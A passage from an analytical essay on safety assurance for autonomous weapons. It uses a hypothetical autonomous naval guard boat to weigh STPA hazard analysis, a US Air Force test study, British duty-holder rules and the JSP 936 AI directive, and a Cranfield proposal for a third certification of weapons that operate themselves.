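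Regan concludes that governments should study the whole system of people and machines, from the decision to develop a weapon to its retirement, whether or not the weapon chooses its own targets. Adding a new technology to a unit's existing routine does not by itself improve the unit's work. People and machines adjust to each other, so a narrow change to one part can achieve nothing or make matters worse. A map of how the parts affect each other helps to show where a change would do the most good. Lessons from the field also have to reach the people who plan the next version.

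Regan also points out that people with different jobs need different explanations of the same machine. The boat's engineers need to know how its ship recogniser responds to spray on the lens. The commander needs to know which waters to avoid, and the supervisor needs to know why the boat has just picked out a particular ship.

Most of Regan's essay is about weapons that people fire, but the argument is at least as strong for autonomous weapons. At the anchorage, people have most of their influence before the watch begins, when they choose the box, the hours and how certain the boat must be. If they choose badly, the supervisor has perhaps 50 seconds to correct the mistake.

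The essay's weakness is that it offers no way to tell when a navy's analysis is thorough enough. Its one worked example, the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner, shows convincingly that a display can contribute to a human error, but not that a systems analysis would have picked out that display from hundreds of other design choices before anyone died. Regan's further suggestion that many people can share accountability for the result also has difficulties.

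### Reliable at what, and in whose hands

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon has no single level of reliability, in reply to the common criticism that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to tell soldiers from civilians. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a swamp and jam more often in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get better results from it than a novice. Wood therefore thinks people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for task X when user Y uses it.

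The argument depends on the claim that nobody can rely on a weapon without being able to predict what it will do. Some people predict better than others, as when a dog's behaviour is obvious to its owner but baffles a stranger. Wood's military example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source within its field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone launches it where both are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has behaved as an informed user would expect, and Wood blames the user for launching it in the wrong place.

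A fair comparison is therefore between people who use autonomous weapons and people who use ordinary ones. In the earlier comparison, the autonomous boat made a fifth as many wrongful attacks as a crewed launch, assuming a supervisor who stops nine attacks in ten. With a supervisor who stops only half, the same software wrongly attacks 1 fishing boat in 2,000, the same rate as the launch.

Wood accepts that a machine that can fight only inside an enemy trench, and only for a short time, may need no supervisor, because an artillery crew shelling the same trench also makes no new judgements between rounds. Wood does not expect autonomous weapons to save much labour. A robot rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, and its reliability would depend on how well they did their jobs.

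The reasoning counts against both condemning all autonomous weapons as unreliable and certifying one for general use. A manufacturer could also use it to blame any death on an incompetent user, so Y must be the sort of person the navy will actually put on watch, including a newly posted supervisor at four in the morning.

Learned software is harder to assure because even its engineers may be unable to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar vessel. Wood answers that combat dogs are just as opaque and can still be highly reliable. That is true, but handlers get to know their dogs by working with them over time, whereas a software update can change a boat's behaviour overnight.

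### How STPA works

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find dangerous interactions before they cause accidents. STPA treats safety as a control problem. An analyst asks what the system must never do, who or what is supposed to prevent it, and how that control could go wrong. Leveson and Thomas divide the work into four steps.

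The analyst first lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system cannot accept. For the boat, these include the death of a fisherman or of an enemy who has surrendered, the death of one of the navy's own people, and the loss of a supply ship. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. Three will do here:

- H1: the force has a live weapon aimed at people it must not attack.
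- H2: an attacker is within range of the supply ships and nobody is stopping it.
- H3: sailors or mechanics are working beside a gun that can fire.

Each hazard concerns the whole system and leaves the cause open. "The camera has failed" would not qualify, because it is only one possible cause of H1. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, so H1 becomes a rule that the force must never aim a live weapon at people it must not attack. H2 is included because a boat that never fires would satisfy the constraints from the other two hazards.

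The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom, with commands running down the page and information running back up. At the anchorage, the designers determine how the software behaves, the commander gives it a box and permission to fire, the supervisor can stop it, and the software directs the gun. Trial results, incident reports and the sensor picture run back up.

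Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. The diagram does not assume that anyone obeys a command or that the information is correct. Drawing it can still expose a gap, such as the one in California, where the towboat captain could see what the drone was doing but had no means of controlling it.

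In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for unsafe control actions, which can take four forms. The supervisor's stop order can illustrate all of them:

- Not giving the order is unsafe when the gun is about to fire on a fishing boat.
- Giving it is unsafe when the gun is about to fire on an attacker.
- Giving it at the wrong time, or in the wrong order, is unsafe if the gun has already fired.
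- If the order lasts only while the supervisor holds down a button, letting go too soon or holding on too long can be unsafe.

The analyst has to describe the real circumstances, not what the controller believed. "The boat fires on a fishing vessel" is an unsafe control action, and the analyst records the mistaken label later, as a cause. The analyst lists the action even if a safeguard might prevent the harm, because STPA considers the worst case.

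The table works through some unsafe actions for the boat, with the hazard each could lead to and a requirement that would prevent it.

| Who acts | Unsafe control action | Form | Safety requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | They activate an update while the commander and supervisors know only the old version (H1, H2) | Given when unsafe | The boat runs an update only after its commander and supervisors have trained on it |
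| Commander | The commander leaves permission to fire in force after the fishing fleet has moved into the box (H1) | Lasts too long | Permission lapses when traffic exceeds the planned level, unless the commander renews it |
| Supervisor (operator) | The supervisor sends a stop order after the boat has opened fire on a fishing vessel (H1) | Too late | The boat shows the supervisor each target and waits a set time before firing |
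| Machine | The software fires on a craft whose crew has surrendered (H1) | Given when unsafe | The boat holds fire on any craft that has stopped until the supervisor approves the shot |
| Machine | The software does not fire on an attacker within range (H2) | Not given | The boat alerts the supply ships' gunners as soon as it cannot or will not fire |
| Maintainers | They load ammunition before they check the gun lock (H3) | Wrong order | The ammunition hatch opens only after the lock has passed its check |

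Some of these requirements conflict. If the boat waits 15 seconds for a stop order, an attacker approaching at 40 knots comes about 300 metres closer, which is nearly a third of the distance if the boat first detected it at 1 km. STPA helps the navy notice this conflict while the design is still easy to change, but it cannot determine how long the boat should wait.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. A computer may have broken down, a procedure may be wrong, another controller may have sent a bad command, or the controller's picture of the situation may be false. Other scenarios explain why a correct command would have no effect. For example, the supervisor may send the stop order in time, but a faulty aerial on the boat may fail to receive it.

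To cover deliberate attacks, Leveson and Thomas add one question about how an enemy could forge, alter, block or intercept each signal. The question is useful for a weapon because the analyst can ask it without knowing how often an enemy will try.

### An update that undoes the commander's training

Suppose the boat's original software abandons a target that turns away. The commander learns this in training. A fishing crew that the boat challenges by mistake can save itself by changing course, so the commander draws the box close to the fishing ground and tells the fishermen by radio to turn away if the boat approaches. Enemy crews then begin to turn away and come back, so the designers update the boat to keep tracking a vessel after it turns and to fire if it returns. The next fishing crew that the boat mislabels turns away as instructed, waits a few minutes, goes back for its nets and comes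 under fire.

Engineers who tested the new software by itself might find nothing wrong. It mislabels no more vessels than before, and it handles the enemy's trick as the designers intended. The commander has also followed the training. The danger comes from the difference between what the boat now does and what the commander thinks it does.

An analyst using STPA has a good chance of finding that difference, because the method requires the analyst to list what each controller believes and where the information comes from. If only the maintainers are told about the update, the diagram has no line carrying that information to the commander. The first requirement in the table would fix this omission.

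*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reaches a similar rule by applying STPA to frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. For the navy, "at all times" would mean that an update and the training for it have to arrive together.

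Some machines change their behaviour while running, without an update that someone could withhold. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, extended the method to such machines and applied it to three systems from the literature. They concluded that engineers can use it at the design stage. This shows that the analysis is possible, but not that it catches the changes that matter.

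### A test with an autonomous wingman

The most detailed military comparison is a US Air Force study, *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016). Montes studied a flight test in which an aircraft flew itself in formation with a crewed one. A safety pilot sat in the autonomous aircraft and could take over at any moment. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school wrote the usual safety plan. Montes, an Air Force major whose doctoral supervisor was Leveson, wrote a second plan using STPA and did not read the students' safety measures before finishing it.

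| | Usual plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or unsafe control actions | 3 | 392 |
| Time to write | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Length | 23 pages | 32 pages |
| Overall risk level | Yes | No |

The figure of 392 overstates the difference between the two analyses, because each of the students' three causes (aircrew error, a software error and losing sight of the other aircraft) could cover dozens of the actions on Montes's list. About 250 of the 392 concerned the new equipment or the test arrangements, and the rest included dangers of normal flying. The number of new precautions is a better measure. The STPA plan had 46 precautions meant to prevent a hazard, and 28 of them were not in the students' plan.

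Two of Montes's discoveries show the kind of problem the method is good at finding. A pilot setting the height difference between the aircraft had to type one more digit than on similar equipment. Forgetting that digit would give a tenth of the intended separation, so 600 feet would become 60. Montes's plan therefore had the pilot read the number aloud to the safety pilot. The lead pilot could also press a button to send the wingman a request, but nothing on the display confirmed that it had been received. In both cases the equipment worked as its designers intended, but it made a human mistake likely.

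The students' plan had one precaution that Montes's lacked, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. Montes had set limits only above sea level, although some of the routes ran near mountains. Using STPA, Montes had identified flying too close to the ground as a hazard, but the students, who knew the project better, had the more suitable safeguard.

Montes then asked flight testers at the same base to compare the two plans. Twelve volunteered and eight finished the survey. When made to choose between the plans, seven of the eight found the STPA plan more informative, seven found it easier to put into practice and six found it easier to understand. Three of the eight had helped write the usual plan, and all three preferred the STPA plan.

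Montes calculated that the two seven-to-one results were statistically significant, but the method is unreliable with so few people. If the testers had no real preference, the exact chance of a split at least that lopsided in either direction would be 18/256, or about 7%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The testers also knew who had written the STPA plan, and most of their briefing had been about STPA. Their opinions are encouraging, but weaker evidence than the altitude setting. Nobody flew the test under both plans to see which was safer.

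Leveson and Thomas make the much larger claim that, in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. They developed the method, so they have an interest in the result. Montes's experience contradicts the claim about time. The STPA plan took six times as long as the Air Force's usual plan, and Montes estimates that it would have taken four times as long under ideal conditions. But the usual plan was not a formal hazard analysis, and Montes notes that any formal method would have taken longer. STPA could still take less time than a thorough analysis of every component.

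### No probability at the end

American officials need a grade for each risk before they can accept it. An STPA analyst can give them a long list of things that must not happen, but not a grade. Montes does not recommend any single way to turn such a list into grades and leaves the problem for future research.

Leveson and Thomas reply that the missing figure would often be false. In their view, neither software nor people fail at random the way worn metal does. They also report that engineers on real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely when STPA could show a reasonable way for them to happen. Even hardware figures can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two malfunctioned within two weeks.

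These examples show that some probabilities are worthless, but a navy still needs others. The boat's software may respond identically to identical pictures, but the fishing boats, weather and light vary, so it has a real error rate in a given stretch of water, which testers can estimate. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether the uncrewed boat is better than a crewed launch. Similarly, an engineer who has money to prevent only ten of 40 possible accidents needs to know how likely each one is, because severity alone isn't enough to choose sensibly.

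The two approaches work better together. Leveson and Thomas recommend using STPA to design tests. An analyst might use the analysis to identify the danger of a commander with outdated training, and testers could then run the new software with such a commander and count the mistakes.

### Where the system stops

Critics can fairly object that an analyst may draw the boundary of "the system" almost anywhere. Leveson and Thomas accept that a system is an abstraction, and they advise including the parts over which its designers have some control. That advice does not give the boat a single boundary, because different people control different things. The engineers cannot move the fishermen, so to them the fishing traffic is part of the environment. The commander can warn the fishermen or move the box, so an analysis for the commander should include both. If an analysis leaves out the navy's personnel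 office, a shortage of supervisors will appear to be outside anyone's control, although it results from somebody's decision.

Deadlines also tend to narrow what test planners examine. Montes expected that planners would rarely have time to start with the senior officers in charge of a test centre, and would concentrate on the equipment and the people around it. But senior officers' decisions about schedules and staffing can also cause accidents.

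People who certify components also have to draw a boundary. They usually draw it at the machine's casing, which is easy to see but leaves out the supervisor. Whether assuring a component or the whole system, the analyst should write down what is outside the boundary and why. The analyst can check the boundary against the assumptions in the safety case. If the safety case assumes a rested supervisor, the people who set the watch rota belong inside the system.

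Deciding what counts as a loss is also difficult. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as an aircraft crash. It argues that such agreement is often missing for AI and that analysts need to adapt the method. For the boat, people might disagree about how to weigh the fishermen's safety against the supply ships', and the fishermen will have no say unless someone lists them as stakeholders.

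### What the work costs

Sixty hours is six times what a safety plan used to take, but it is only a week and a half of one person's time. Ten times as much analysis for the boat would take one person about 15 weeks, far less than the 375 days of passing traffic that a single boat would need for 30,000 clean trials. The length of the results is a bigger problem. A busy official is unlikely to read 392 unsafe actions carefully, and some of the testers Montes surveyed worried that the material would be hard to navigate on a larger project. One also warned that either kind of plan could place too many restrictions on a test before anyone understood the system properly.

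Meeting the requirements would probably take more work than finding them. If the navy updates its boats every month and each update requires two days of training, every supervisor will spend 24 working days a year in training. The navy could require training only for updates that change how the boat responds to other vessels. Someone would then have to identify those updates, and the designers who know the code may not know which of the boat's behaviors the commander has come to rely on.

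## A British proposal for certifying a weapon that operates itself

In Britain, one group certifies military equipment and another is responsible for how the armed forces use it. Peter Spayne, a weapon engineer in the Royal Navy, and three colleagues at Cranfield University think neither group clearly covers an autonomous weapon. They propose a third certificate for it, alongside the two the navy already uses.

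### From the Nimrod to the duty holder

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, described a culture of "paper safety" and blamed excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing and a lack of input from operators. The inquiry made 84 recommendations in 2009. Many of them aimed to clarify who was responsible for what, according to Haddon-Cave's speech *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary).

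The ministry responded by appointing duty holders, first in aviation and later for dangerous activities of all kinds. The current rules, in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 5* (2026), set out four levels. The highest is the executive duty holder, who for the armed forces is the Chief of the Defence Staff. The senior duty holder, typically the head of a service, decides how much risk the operating and delivery duty holders below may hold. For the armed boat at the anchorage, the operating duty holder might be an admiral ashore, and the delivery duty holder the officer who runs the guard-boat unit. Duty holders are usually in the chain of command, whereas the Americans who accept a weapon's risks mostly work in procurement.

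Each duty holder accepts the job by letter, takes a course and should control enough money to reduce the risks. A duty holder who cannot make a risk both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must pass it up the chain, ultimately to the Secretary of State for Defence. The activity should stop in the meantime, unless ministers have already endorsed an overwhelming operational need for it. The ministry also concedes that a duty holder may be unable to stop an activity that is critical to an operation; guarding supply ships under threat could easily be such an activity.

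This system covers risks to the fishermen. DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, appoints its own duty holders for activities that endanger life, including the lives of uninvolved members of the public (DE&S, 2024). The rules grew out of an air accident, and they apply less easily to a surrendered enemy crew.

Two statements support a duty holder's decision. The first, made by engineers, is that the equipment is "safe to operate", and DE&S (2022) lists chief engineers among the people who give final approval. The second is that trained people will "operate safely", for which DE&S (2025) makes the duty holder accountable. The MEAP17 Panel (2017), which audited Britain's military aviation regulator, found that the regulated community thought duty holding added real value. That opinion is about crewed aircraft and doesn't show how well duty holding would work for a machine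 that chooses its own targets.

### What the ministry's AI rules add

The Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The current version, 1.1, dates from November 2024 and was due for its two-year review in November 2026. The directive requires each main defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure its AI projects have suitable assurance.

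Several of its requirements would affect the boat. Engineers must define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, and somebody must monitor both those conditions and the AI's performance during use. After an update, testers must check the old behaviours as well as the new ones. The project must show that its division of work between people and software leaves no "accountability gap". If the boat behaves outside acceptable bounds, the navy must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. The AI will be too hard to assure in some applications, and the ministry forbids its use in those.

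A project's level of risk determines who approves it. Individual defence organisations can approve projects with Minor or Moderate risk, while those with Major risk go to a defence-wide body. Projects with Severe or Critical risk go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

Officials base the rating on residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". That assumption is generous for the boat, because on the earlier figures a tired supervisor lets through five times as many wrongful attacks as an alert one. A project team that assumes an alert supervisor could therefore get its approval from a more junior body, even though the danger to fishermen depends on how alert the supervisor on duty is.

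The ministry admits that JSP 936 is in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since filled in some of the detail with a practitioner's handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the centre treats assurance in the handbook as a repeating cycle and asks for "system cards", which record the risks and surroundings of a whole system as well as the performance of its model. The handbook's material on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

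### The case for a third statement

*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of a handgun. Certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance show that the gun is safe to operate. The soldier's training supports the claim that the soldier will judge correctly when to pull the trigger. Cars and their drivers are likewise tested separately. If software in the gun decides when to fire, the judgement that soldiers were trained to make becomes part of the equipment.

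*Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a 2024 conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, explains why neither group can assess that judgement. The navy's training authorities know how to teach and examine people, but they can't check the data that trained a neural network. Equipment authorities know how to grade conventional software, but they can't use the usual methods on a model whose decisions are unpredictable. Spayne and colleagues picture the two statements as circles that move towards each other and overlap as autonomy rises. For the overlap, they want specialists to certify that the weapon is "safe to operate itself safely". The two older statements would remain, because the boat's engine could still catch fire and its mechanics would still need training.

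The navy could instead keep two statements and ask for more evidence, as its regulator already does for uncrewed vessels. Under the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), owners must produce more evidence of safe operation as a vessel becomes more autonomous or goes further from its controller, and a weapon on board counts as a hazard to consider. Asking for more evidence is simpler than inventing a certificate, but everyone can comply without anyone having examined the training data closely. A third statement would make someone responsible for doing so.

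The proposal also filled a larger gap when it was developed than it does now. Cranfield University says that "no policy exists" in the overlap. But three weeks after the journal article became free to read in October 2024, the ministry published JSP 936, which includes rules on training data and monitoring.

### Autonomy as a setting

Spayne and colleagues treat autonomy as a state that an operator should be able to turn up or down, whereas many people speak of a weapon as either autonomous or not. The table applies their scale of autonomy to the boat.

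| Degree | Meaning | On the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person controls everything from elsewhere | The supervisor steers and fires |
| 1, assisted | Software does a simple task | Software holds a heading |
| 2, partial | Software responds to more complex inputs | Software also slows down for other vessels |
| 3, conditional | The system acts independently in a defined area, and a person can override it | The boat selects targets and fires inside its 10 km box |
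| 4, high | The area is less restricted, and override is very rare | The boat hunts along the coast |
| 5, full | Nobody can override the system | The supervisor has no stop order |

The same boat might travel to the anchorage by remote control, guard it at degree 3 and go back to remote control when the fishing fleet arrives. Functions could also have different settings, so software could steer while a person controlled the gun. For a small warship, Spayne and colleagues imagine five crewing states. In the most dangerous state, the crew leaves, the ship fights by itself, and some compartments may have their oxygen removed to prevent fires.

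The British proposal includes a practical lesson from developers of autonomous ships and cars who assumed nobody would ever need to take over. Some left out manual controls, then had to fit them later or abandon trials.

The scale combines how widely a machine may roam with whether anyone can stop it, but these can vary separately, which matters for weapons. A Harpy flies inside a set boundary, as at degree 3, but apparently no one can call off its attack, as at degree 5. No one could stop the boat either if an enemy jammed the supervisor's radio. Spayne and colleagues reserve degree 5 for machines that would never need a person to intervene, which they consider impossible for now. But an engineer or an enemy can remove the override from a machine that badly needs one.

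Changing the setting also creates risk. A supervisor who suddenly takes control of the gun has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful. The towing accident in California began when an operator unlocked a drone boat's autonomy mode by mistake. A certificate therefore has to cover the moves between settings as well as each setting. The proposal's diagrams show two separate statements at degree 2 and a full overlap at degree 4, which leaves open how the statements relate at degree 3, the boat's setting at the anchorage.

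### Eight layers around one boat

To support the new statement, Spayne and colleagues want specialists to examine eight layers, from the calculations inside the weapon to its effects on people nearby. At the anchorage, the layers might cover the following.

| Layer | What the specialists examine | On the boat |
|---|---|---|
| −2, computation | Individual calculations, where reasonably practicable | How the ship recogniser turns a picture into a label |
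| −1, architecture | Conventional hardware and software | The radio, gun lock and monitoring program |
| 0, platform | The system's boundary and the demands on its operators | The boat, its gun, and the supervisor's screen and training |
| 1, system of systems | Other machines and people it may meet, by design or accident | Supply ships, towboats, fishing boats and other guard boats |
| 2, operating environment | Local conditions and sources of live data | Weather, fishing seasons and recordings from the watch |
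| 2a, data | Training data, shared data and simulators | Whether the pictures include local fishing boats and have the right labels |
| 3, deployment | Performance during live operations | A log of every label, shot and stop order |
| 4, real-world impact | Social, political and economic effects | Fishermen who lose income because they avoid the box |

The outermost layer is the most original. An American engineer grading mishaps would record a fisherman's death but would have no obvious place to record that a village can no longer fish. The innermost layer is the least convincing because a complex system contains, by the researchers' own account, billions of calculations, and confirming that each one is arithmetically correct would not show whether the boat can tell a trawler from a gunboat. The qualifier "where reasonably practicable" may in practice excuse most of this checking.

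The layers are a useful list of places to look for dangers, but they don't provide a method for finding them. In the earlier example, the commander had told fishermen to turn away, and then an update made the boat keep tracking vessels that did. Someone working through the platform and deployment layers might notice the danger, but an analyst using STPA would be more likely to, so the navy could sensibly use STPA when working through the layers.

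Spayne and colleagues also set no pass marks, such as a limit on how often the boat may mislabel a vessel. They don't say what should happen if seven layers look sound and the eighth does not.

### Six steps, with a chance to stop

The navy would examine these layers in a sequence of six steps. Before buying anything, it agrees definitions, requirements and governance. It then maps the whole system and its intended surroundings, a step the researchers call "cartography". Third, it assesses risk, considering how controllable the machine is and whether an operator can work out what is happening when the machine's state changes. Spayne and colleagues suggest that a language model could help to assess a vast number of combinations of events and conditions. That could produce a useful list of dangers, though the navy would still need trials to learn how often they occur.

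At the fourth step the navy decides whether to continue. It has to ask what the project will cost, whether the weapon needs autonomy, and if so for which functions. The alternative for the boat might be a remotely controlled gun. The navy could test whether a sailor at a screen decides well enough in the 50 seconds or less that a fast attacker might allow. If so, it could let software do the dull work of patrolling and leave every decision to fire to the sailor. This step is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it comes before the main spending on development, when the project is still easy to cancel. However, the proposal doesn't include the questions, so an enthusiastic project team could write ones that its project was sure to pass.

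Monitoring, the fifth step, continues through development, model training and service at sea, and its results go back to the mapping step. The last step is disposal, which also requires the navy to have a plan for withdrawing the weapon in an emergency. When the boat retires, the navy would remove secrets from its data and use the rest to train its successors.

Spayne and colleagues want the navy to consider every layer at every step, which makes 48 combinations. They also want it to check eight aspects of military capability, including training, doctrine and logistics, at three levels of the system, which adds another 24. Haddon-Cave complained of safety cases whose readers could not "see the wood for the trees", and a file with 72 headings could easily have the same problem. Spayne and colleagues recognise some of this risk, and warn against creating a "cottage industry" of autonomy assurance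 where nobody needs it.

### Earning full accreditation at sea

A weapon that completes this work would at first receive only interim accreditation, for a specific environment. It would earn full accreditation after extensive operational use with a consistently safe record, and the navy could withdraw accreditation at any time. Spayne and colleagues accept that complete assurance is impossible, because nobody can know how the machine will respond to every new situation. They think people can come to rely on it as they rely on a colleague, by watching it do the job well many times.

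But the boat can only build its record among real fishermen. Suppose the navy wants 30,000 clean passes, enough to support a claim that the boat wrongly attacks fewer than 1 fishing boat in 10,000. A boat with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would attack three fishing boats, on average, in that many passes. Even a boat with a tenth of that rate would have a 26% chance of attacking at least one. The fishermen would bear this risk to provide evidence, as patients in a drug trial do, but they wouldn't know about the trial and so couldn't refuse.

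This doesn't rule out interim accreditation. A crewed launch that wrongly attacks 1 fishing boat in 2,000 would attack 15 in the same number of passes, so people would also die if the navy kept a better machine in port. But the navy needs good grounds for thinking the machine is better before unlocking its gun, and patrols with the gun locked could provide many of them. Spayne and colleagues don't set a minimum amount of evidence for interim accreditation, and without one the navy could end up fielding a weapon that hasn't been tested enough.

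The navy could start more cautiously by using the adjustable setting to have a supervisor approve each shot. It would have to record every shot the supervisor refused, since each one may be a mistake the boat would have made alone. If it counted only the shots fired, a dangerous boat with a careful supervisor would appear safe.

The feedback loop causes a different problem, because the proposal depends on a weapon that keeps adapting and on a long record for one version of it, but the navy can't have both. Spayne and colleagues want live data from the anchorage to go back to the people who prepare the training data, so that they can tune the weapon to its surroundings. Each retraining restarts the count of clean passes. A boat retrained every month has about 2,400 passes per version, so a clean month shows only that its error rate is probably below about 1 in 800. Ten boats with the same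 software would lower that limit to 1 in 8,000.

Someone also has to notice the failures. If the boat mistakes another vessel for an attack craft and sinks it at night, the log may show a successful attack, and the only people who could report the mistake may be dead. A trustworthy record needs investigators who can establish what the vessel was without relying on the boat's classification.

### What twenty interviews can show

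Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the ministry and industry. Most confused automated systems with autonomous ones, despite detailed knowledge of equipment such as Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles. The researchers partly blame misleading scales of autonomy, including one from the International Maritime Organization that mostly describes kinds of remote control.

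The proposal uses a fire on a ship to distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous systems. An automatic alarm sounds when it detects smoke. An automated system combines readings of heat and smoke, then looks up the response in a fixed table. An autonomous system takes into account the position of the crew, the state of the fuel tanks and the ship's mission, and might decide to seal the compartment and remove its oxygen with engineers still inside. No table could list all its possible decisions in advance.

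People who disagree with this distinction may be using a different definition. An interviewee who called Phalanx autonomous would be wrong by the researchers' definition but right by the Pentagon's, which doesn't depend on how simple a weapon's rules are. The interviews are still good evidence that people who buy, build and use these weapons don't share a vocabulary. This is dangerous because two people can sign the same form and mean different things by it.

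The interviewees all agreed that autonomy should be adjustable. The interviews can't show that the layers find faults or that interim accreditation keeps bad weapons out of service, because nobody had put a weapon through the process. They are also a poor independent check on the framework, because Cranfield University reports that the researchers used them to refine it. Researchers could get better evidence by having two teams assess the same weapon with planted faults, one using the layers and the other the existing British rules, and counting the faults each team found.

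Workshops might provide some of this evidence. According to Cranfield University, the project was due to run from June 2022 to June 2026, presentations of the framework had provoked "fierce debate", and the framework was being tested in workshops before final publication. In May 2026 the university still listed Spayne as a doctoral student. Neither a thesis nor workshop results seem to have appeared since, and apparently no one has published a reply to the framework.

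### Autonomy as the exception

In 2024 Spayne and colleagues concluded that buying systems meant to operate autonomously by default was "unviable at this time". They argued that people had underestimated the cost of assurance, and that managing risks and preparing data cost far more for autonomous systems than for manual or automated equipment. They would reserve autonomy mainly for emergencies, such as when an operator can no longer act.

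The British government is moving towards much wider use of autonomous systems. It plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on them by 2030, War on the Rocks reports. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A minister has since told Parliament that people must remain involved when weapons detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

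The argument about cost needs better support. Spayne and colleagues give no figures, and they cite a news article about a cancelled British drone as evidence that expense has stopped earlier projects. AI has also improved a great deal since 2024. A better ship recogniser is more likely to get through 30,000 passes without a mistake, but the navy still has to observe all 30,000, so better AI reduces the burden less than a manufacturer might suggest.

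Keeping autonomy for emergencies also conflicts with interim accreditation. If the boat selects its own targets during only 1% of its time on guard, it meets fewer than one fishing boat a day in that mode and needs about a century to log 30,000 passes. Emergencies are likely to bring smoke, jamming and damaged sensors, so the record from calm days would be little evidence of how the boat performs in them. The navy would have to rely on simulation and staged trials to assess emergency use, which is the use the researchers favour.

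### Who would sign

Spayne and colleagues call for specialists but don't say who should sign. The chief engineer who signs "safe to operate" understands the boat's construction but doesn't decide where it goes. The duty holder can restrict or stop its use but probably can't judge a set of training pictures. A Responsible AI Senior Officer has to make sure that assurance takes place across a whole organisation, rather than vouch for one boat.

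A third signature could even make a dangerous gap harder to see. After the update that changed how the boat treats vessels that turn away, an engineer could truthfully certify that the gun and engine were sound, a training officer that the commander had passed the course, and an AI specialist that the new model mislabelled no more vessels than the old one. The fishermen would still come under fire, because none of the three had to check whether the course matched the updated boat.

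It is probably best to separate judging the evidence from deciding to take the risk. The Naval Authority, which already certifies naval equipment, could employ data scientists and sign that the evidence supports a stated error rate with a particular kind of supervisor in particular waters. The operating duty holder would then check that the boat's crew, orders and software match those conditions, and sign for its use at this anchorage. The duty holder's signature should lapse when the crew, orders or software change.

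The navy may struggle to find people competent to sign. When the ministry issued JSP 936, it had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that several factors limit the supply of AI assurance services. techUK's summary of that work, which has the same title, lists skills gaps and unclear regulatory guidance among them.

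## The view that the commander should own the risk

If specialists can't settle whether the boat is safe enough, the navy could let the commander who uses it decide whether it goes on watch. Engineers, testers and lawyers would advise, and the commander would answer for what the boat did there.

Commanders already make decisions of this kind. An artillery officer who orders fire on a crossroads at night can't see who is there when the shells land, and can't call the shells back. An officer who lays a minefield at sea doesn't know which ship will cross it, or when. Both judge beforehand where the enemy is likely to be, who else might be there and whether the attack is worth the danger. The boat's commander does the same by choosing the box, the hours, the type of target and the rules for firing.

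Those choices can protect fishermen as effectively as a person watching a screen does. In the earlier example, 20 fishing boats cross the box in each watch and the supervisor stops nine in ten wrongful attacks. A commander who moves the box so that only two fishing boats cross it also prevents nine in ten, and has hours to decide, whereas the supervisor may have less than 50 seconds. The commander also knows things that a certifier ashore can't, such as how badly the fleet needs the supply ships' fuel tonight and whether a crewed launch is free to guard those ships instead.

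The comparison with artillery has a weakness. Gunners know roughly how far their shells stray. If half the shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point and the nearest house is 2 km away, the officer can see from a map that the house is fairly safe. But the boat's mistakes depend on how its software classifies a vessel's appearance, so they could happen anywhere in the box. The commander can't see that danger on a map and has to rely on the people who tested the software.

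### Hold, tight and free

Air defence units have a well-established way for one officer to control the shots that others take. Aircraft arrive too fast for a senior officer to approve each shot, so the officer gives the crews one of three weapons control orders. The last column of the table applies these orders to the boat.

| Order | What an air defence crew may fire at | What the boat might fire at |
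|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | Only a vessel that the supervisor has ordered it to attack |
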